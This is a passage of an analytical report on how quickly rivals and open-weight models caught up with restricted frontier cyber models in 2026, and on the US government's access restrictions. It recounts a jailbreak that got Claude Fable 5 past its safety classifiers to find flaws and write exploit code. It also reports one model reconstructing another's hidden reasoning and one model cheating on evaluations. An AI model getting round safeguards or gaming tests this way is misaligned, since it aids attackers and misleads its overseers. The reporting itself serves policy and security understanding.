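The result is the same however fast costs fall. A company that would otherwise lead by six months could lead by about a year. This is probably an upper limit, since followers can still distil the leader's older models and those of its competitors.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. The best evidence that followers value a leader's newest output comes from Anthropic. When it released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. This shows that MiniMax wanted the new model's output, but not how much longer MiniMax would have taken without it.

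DeepSeek, however, produced R1, a strong reasoning model, four months after the o1 preview, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, the part most useful to a distiller. It could do so largely because reinforcement learning lets a model find good reasoning steps by itself when a program can check the final answers. Withholding output should therefore delay followers less in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy, than in work that only an expert can judge. Companies can also try to reconstruct what a leader hides. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step how it might have reached an answer.

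A leader that withholds its best model may also lose part of the benefit by selling products derived from it. Developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Followers who train on a smaller model's answers can then gain some of the withheld model's abilities, though not those the smaller model failed to learn.

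## Claude Mythos Preview: how long a restricted cyber model stayed ahead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at breaking into software. The company gave it only to about 50 organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Within five months, Chinese open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview on some hacking tests. They were still well behind the best American models at long attacks on whole networks, partly because the American models had also improved.

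### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, and an exploit is a working method of misusing it. Writing an exploit used to take a skilled person weeks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because the model could do this work with little help. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. The model gained this ability as it got better at reasoning about code and working independently, though Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking.

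The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, began on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. The partners could use the model to check their own software and open-source programs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of the programme's effects, notes that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement.

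Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2* reports that partners would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June. Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not join because Anthropic already barred them from all its models.

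Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

A shortage of chips might have kept the model from the public even without the security concerns. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* cites leaks and indirect estimates that put Mythos Preview at around 10 trillion weights. By its rough calculation, the hardware that serves one user of such a model could serve more than 30 users of Google's much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. The size estimate is speculative, but it is consistent with the model's high price. If the estimate is right, caution and limited compute were both reasons for a small release, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

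### Daybreak

OpenAI let in many more people but gave them different levels of access. Its programme, Daybreak, has thousands of members who work in security. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI divided it into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026): Daybreak Blue, for defenders, and Daybreak Red, which offers advanced or unreleased models to people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

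OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained about refusals. A filter that avoids this problem is hard to write because a defender checking whether a flaw is serious may ask for the same thing as a criminal. Daybreak therefore checks the person as well as the request. Members must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and sign legal statements, according to The Next Web. From September, individual accounts also needed a physical security key.

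GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected Daybreak organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, but OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers.

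OpenAI restricted some of Astra's capabilities, whereas Anthropic had restricted access to the whole of Mythos Preview. Selling Astra to the public earns more money and lets people use it for harmless work. But OpenAI's filters then have to detect dangerous requests, and competitors can distil the model's unrestricted skills.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI said the model beat Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. OpenAI based this claim on its own tests.

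### Rivals with similar resources

OpenAI matched part of Mythos Preview's ability before the end of April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, rated OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI inferred the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

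The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", takes place in a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts in May and became the first model to finish AISI's other simulated network, in three of ten attempts.

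Anthropic kept a clearer lead in exploit writing. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for a known flaw, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a separate collection of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. That lead lasted about three months, until OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overtook Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

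The public still could not download Mythos Preview. OpenAI kept its models' weights private and limited their least restricted cyber functions to vetted users. As with GPT-3, the first companies to catch up had their own reasons to control access, so Anthropic lost its exclusive position well before attackers could download a similar model.

### Open-weight models in July 2026

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking. It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suited a technically trained person with little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years'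 experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older. In AISI's earlier, unpublished tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

On "The Last Ones", the open-weight models were further behind. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new. AISI considers the results on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill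 or because it loses track of a long task.

These lags do not show how long Mythos Preview stayed ahead, because GLM-5.2 matched models older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's large jump. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

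AISI tests open-weight models because a provider's safeguards do not constrain people who have the weights. Defenders therefore have to plan for attackers who use the full capabilities of any open-weight model.

### Reaching the April level

Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company published at the end of July, was the first open-weight model to come near Mythos Preview on a long attack. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten in April, but with so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

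K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That delay is short compared with Anthropic's.

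How Z.ai's GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, depends on the skill tested. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the results of Z.ai's own tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at detecting flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

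However, GLM-5.3's 54.4% is close to Mythos Preview's 57.2%, although different organisations may have run the two tests in different ways. Anthropic found a similar result when it compared the two models itself in September, with GLM-5.3 producing working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, an article from a Swedish business site, gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time. The figures would also fit a real advantage for Mythos Preview of up to about six percentage points.

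Anthropic has a stake in how a Chinese competitor is judged, but NIST's estimate agrees with Anthropic's result. NIST put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

| Test | Mythos Preview | First similar open-weight result | Time from 7 April to published weights |
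|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", completed attempts | 3 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | under 4 months |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | GLM-5.3: 54.4% in Z.ai's own test | nearly 5 months |
| Anthropic's exploit test | 56 of 410 | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | nearly 5 months |

Launch partners had a somewhat longer lead because they were using the model in March. Still, the open-weight developers caught up with the April jump about as quickly as they had with earlier, smaller advances, and slightly sooner than the six to 12 months Anthropic expected other companies to take. Their lag was also close to the general three to six months between open and closed models.

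### Long attacks and newer models

GLM-5.3 was much less impressive when it had to carry out a whole attack. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose an attack route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

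In separate assessments, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve. The scenarios differed, so the exact ratios mean little, but the choice of scenarios probably can't explain such a large gap. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In August 2026, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to finish a scenario. If those two events are comparable, open-weight models were about eight months behind at long attacks, which is close to AISI's figure of seven.

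The closed models have kept improving. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it could finish, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model generation that had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, failed every time. A follower that catches up with Mythos Preview may therefore still be far from the frontier.

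Compute also limits this kind of attack less than the models' size might suggest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A follower may need years of investment to train such a model, but anyone with unrestricted access to it could afford the attack.

AISI gives several reasons why the result doesn't prove that these models can break into any well-defended company. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and unlike most real companies, this one used no cloud services. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.

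### The claim that DeepSeek is nearly equal

In November 2026 several news sites reported that open-weight models had almost caught up with OpenAI's best restricted model. The reports trace back to WIRED's description of a test by Vals, an AI evaluation company. Vals built two simulated networks. In the first, a model had to break into a company through its public website. In the second, it had to break into one company to reach another.

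OpenAI's model achieved 81% of the goals and DeepSeek's achieved 73%, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. In the harder network, which involved a longer attack, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek's reached 21 (68%). If the overall figures are simple averages of the two networks, the models roughly tied in the easier one, at about 75% for OpenAI's and 78% for DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's overall lead came from the harder one.

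The OpenAI model in the Vals test was GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. *Hacking-Skills* (2026), in the German magazine t3n, calls it OpenAI's most capable known model, and The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* calls it the company's most advanced for cyber tasks. OpenAI's statements make both descriptions unlikely. It had named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level, and on 5 November it said that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most cyber work. Vals tested neither model. Its result supports the claim that DeepSeek is close to one of OpenAI's restricted models on fairly simple attacks, but not the claim that it is close to the strongest.

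The difference in cost may matter as much as the difference in skill. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so the price of one OpenAI run buys between about 6 and 23 DeepSeek runs. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs. Repeated runs work well for a defender searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but less well for an attacker on a real network, where failed attempts can set off alarms. They also don't help with a task the model can't do at all, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy suggest.

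### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack, where one failure can end the attempt. In a 32-step attack, a model that completes each step with 96% probability would finish 27% of the time (0.96^32), while one that completes each step with 93% probability would finish 10% of the time. Two models that look nearly equal on short tasks can therefore differ by a factor of almost three on a long attack. This is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them.

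Tests of finding flaws also tend to show smaller gaps than tests of exploiting them. Semgrep, a company that makes code-checking tools, tested GLM-5.2 on a common type of website flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see something. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model in the test scored 37% on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Semgrep's technical chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that detection "was never the party trick" and that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

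The software around a model can matter more than the model. Dennison saw the largest differences between a bare request to find flaws and a system that pointed the model at the parts of the program an attacker could reach. Hadrian, a Dutch security company, used such a system with ordinary commercial models and found hundreds of issues in open-source applications within hours. If a tester prepares one model more carefully than another, the results may therefore reflect the preparation rather than the models. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

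A November 2026 test by the Israeli company A Security kept more of the set-up constant. It placed different models inside the same four-agent system and had them attack websites built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 86%. Each website had only 14 flaws, so that difference is a single flaw. The company compared the Chinese models only with closed models that the public can buy, so the test doesn't show how they compare with restricted ones.

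Memorised code can raise scores too. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. Reviewers found that code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original can notice what has changed, but this does not help it find a flaw that has always been there. Closed models also use remembered code, so the effect does not necessarily favour the Chinese models. But scores on well-known code may exaggerate how well any model would do on a company's private software. A Security avoided the problem by building new websites.

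Finally, most of these simulations have no active defenders. A noisy attack gets the same score as a quiet one, although only the quiet one might work against a company with a good security team. If the stronger closed models are also better at avoiding detection, the tests understate their lead. If defenders would catch every model early, differences in the later steps of an attack matter less.

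### What the partners did with the time

According to Anthropic, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but this number does not show how many they would have found without Mythos Preview. Mosk tried to work that out from public records, which normally give each disclosed flaw an identification number, a publication date and a list of affected products. Mosk collected about 177,000 of these records from January 2024 to October 2026.

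The study compares 13 firms with access (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. It covers the six months before and after the launch and estimates

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × access_it + ε_it

N_it is the number of flaws that firm i disclosed in month t. α_i is the firm's usual level, and δ_t covers whatever affected all firms that month. access_it is 1 once the firm has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access. Its estimate is 0.784, which means an increase of about 120%, since e^0.784 is about 2.2. A firm with access disclosed about 36 flaws a month on top of the usual 29.

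Several checks support the result. Disclosures did not diverge when Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier. The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, as one would expect if the model was finding them. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing old reports. The increase also included severe flaws and ones that no automatic test can confirm.

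The main weakness is the comparison group. The Chinese firms are much smaller, averaging 0.6 disclosures a month, and they follow different disclosure rules. They also couldn't use other American models, including GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so part of the 120% may reflect access to those models. Mosk separates out the effect of Anthropic's earlier public models, but not the effect of other companies' models that came out after the launch. Limiting the group to 27 named Chinese technology firms lowers the estimate to about 90%.

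Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40% and only weakly significant. These firms are more like the partners than the Chinese firms are, and they could buy other American models. But this comparison stops in May, before the effect had fully developed, because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. Even compared with the Chinese firms, the estimates for the first two months were only 27% and 68% above February's level. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic gave early access, which would hide part of the effect. The 40% is probably a better guide to what Mythos Preview added in its first two months. The 120% probably better reflects what a large American firm gained over half a year from Mythos Preview and whatever else it had.

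More disclosures do not necessarily make software safer, because attackers can use them against anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Mosk found no sign that this happened more often. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the share would fall even if attackers exploited the same number of flaws, because the partners disclosed many more. The number exploited did not change in the comparison with large firms outside China. These results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers much, but weak evidence that attacks became rarer.

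Repairs kept up with the flaws that firms disclosed. Software makers fixed problems reported by an outside programme as quickly as before, and the main versions of Linux still passed on half of all fixes within a day. Mosk can't tell whether users installed the fixes. The 13 firms disclosed around 470 extra flaws a month, and at that rate they would have needed 21 months to disclose an extra 10,000. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 covers about 50 organisations, which could have disclosed the flaws faster, but many of the flaws probably remained unrepaired when GLM-5.3's weights came out in August.

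The programme also affected people without access. Independent researchers often search big companies' software for flaws and collect a reward for each one. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some firms outside Glasswing may have received more help from human experts because the partners had started to find more flaws themselves.

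### Flaws found through Daybreak

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, it published examples of what the model had found, including at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and a serious one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The model also worked on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, but press accounts differ on what it did there. One says that it developed exploits for 948 flaws and that the software's owners have patched everything OpenAI reported. Another says that it prepared repairs for 948 potential issues. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948. No independent study like Mosk's has compared Daybreak's members with similar organisations outside it.

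The Firefox result suggests that one round of repairs leaves some flaws unfixed. Mozilla had already found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the earlier search probably missed others. If so, defenders who used Mythos Preview in April gained more protection against attackers with models of that strength than against attackers with the next generation. To keep their advantage, defenders need continuing access to models at least as good as the attackers'.

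Open-weight models also help defenders. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a record of 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects. Any organisation can use such a model on its own software without applying to a programme, but attackers get the model at the same time.

In October 2026, a wave of critical flaws came to light in common software, including the code-hosting program GitLab. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people had begun to call it "Black October". He had previously been less worried about open-weight models and cyber attacks, and asks if he was wrong. His best guess is that the wave reflects more people and money going into repairs, and that the number of newly discovered flaws will take a long time to level off. The wave came six to seven months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners and about two months after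 Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The timing alone doesn't establish whether restricted models, open models or human researchers found most of the flaws.

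## The US restrictions of June 2026: who decides on access and who is left out

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but in June the US government began making some of these access decisions. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and officials approved its first customers individually. The government could do this because a few American companies run these models on servers they own or rent, and it has no such power over a model whose weights are already public.

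### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The most important safeguards are classifiers, small AI systems that monitor conversations and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that narrowly avoided being blocked would still fall some way short of helping an attacker.

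Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past this filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and acted on it.

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for the use of either model by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply and that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone.

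The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model when the administration asked. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and had found none.

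Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order kept people from a capability they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese competitor. The result does not rule out a more serious jailbreak, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal one eventually.

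On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

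Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. By Anthropic's account, its customers now face extra refusals meant to prevent something that Opus 4.8 can do anyway.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had often used such "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cover every foreign national.

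The legal reasoning in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, looked odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He did not explain what military use concerned him, or why the order also applied to everyone from Canada or Japan. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

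The larger difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This would clearly apply if Anthropic gave a foreign employee the weights. But Commerce decided in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

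The government could reply that a model's answers can give away the model, since a competitor can distil them by training another model on them. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make an answer an export.

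*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is somewhat more favorable to the government and calls its authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answer that helps someone build tools for cyber attacks. But that argument supports controlling particular answers, while Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

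Legion, a legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the question.

### The approved customers of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which supports that description.

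The preview began the next day with about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Experts from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), which does not list them.

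No law required these restrictions. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks for voluntary testing of advanced models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or clearance system. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that three agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability. The deadline was 1 August, more than five weeks after the White House asked OpenAI to wait, although the tests were supposed to guide such decisions.

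| Step | Date (2026) | How the government acted | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | private letter from Commerce | export regulations, disputed |
| Mythos 5 restored to selected US organisations | 26 June | approval from Commerce | exception to the same ban |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners | 26 June to 9 July | request from the White House | none, OpenAI agreed |
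| End of the ban on Anthropic's models | 30 June | another letter from Commerce | withdrawal of its own requirement |

When reporters wrote that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That is formally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen Commerce take a competitor's main product off the market with one letter. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called the result a de facto licensing regime. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, however, because the company had begun discussing the release with officials before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

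### Why one letter was enough

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Software usually has none, because anyone can copy it. A withheld frontier model does have one, because it runs only in the data centres of its developer and a few large cloud companies. Anthropic sold Fable 5 through its own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, but none of them had a copy, and they had all lost access by midnight on 12 June.

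Because of the compute gap, the government can restrict access to frontier models by dealing with only a few companies. If hundreds of universities and small firms could train and run their own equivalent of Fable 5, Commerce would have had to find and persuade each of them. Instead, nearly all the companies with comparable models are American, depend on American data centres, and want to stay on good terms with the government.

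This kind of control is also blunt. Mythos 5 was already restricted to organisations defending important software, and they lost access along with everyone else. Hashim's newsletter mentions reports that the National Security Agency, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, also lost access during the dispute.

The government had limited control over access to Kimi K2.7. If Lutnick had wanted to remove it too, he could have pressured American companies that host it, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them.

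### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

US officials took up that problem in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions.

The Commerce Department had already circulated draft rules against Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. By July 2026 some of those advisers had left. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, an official warning about security risks, and a rule letting American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability. Officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from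 doing business with the Chinese developers.

The American industry split over these proposals. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use national security to protect their market position. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly defended open models, and an alliance his company had started for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment.

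By early August the administration had backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money, with security added on. That seems too dismissive of the security concern, given how good K3 was at attacking networks, but every company in the dispute did take the side that suited its business.

A ban would have done little to prevent misuse. Most people need a cloud company to run a model as large as K3, so barring American hosts from offering it would mainly have affected law-abiding American customers. An attacker could use a foreign host or rent chips privately. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, had warned that too much pressure on the big cloud companies would push start-ups towards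 "sketchier providers". He expected softer measures, such as public warnings that make banks and other regulated firms nervous about Chinese models. A source close to the government told Axios that something similar was already happening through government purchasing rules and threats of sanctions.

The Chinese government has more power over future open-weight models than the American government does, because it can stop its companies from publishing them. Money.bg's *Вашингтон разгръща плана си срещу китайския изкуствен интелект*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of their weights. Such a rule could stop foreign users from downloading K3's successors, but it would not withdraw K3 itself.

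### Compute thresholds

Legislators in Europe and California have used the compute gap differently. Their laws identify the most powerful models by the compute used to train them, and impose duties on their developers.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU therefore has a written procedure for the kind of step that the US Commerce Department took by private letter.

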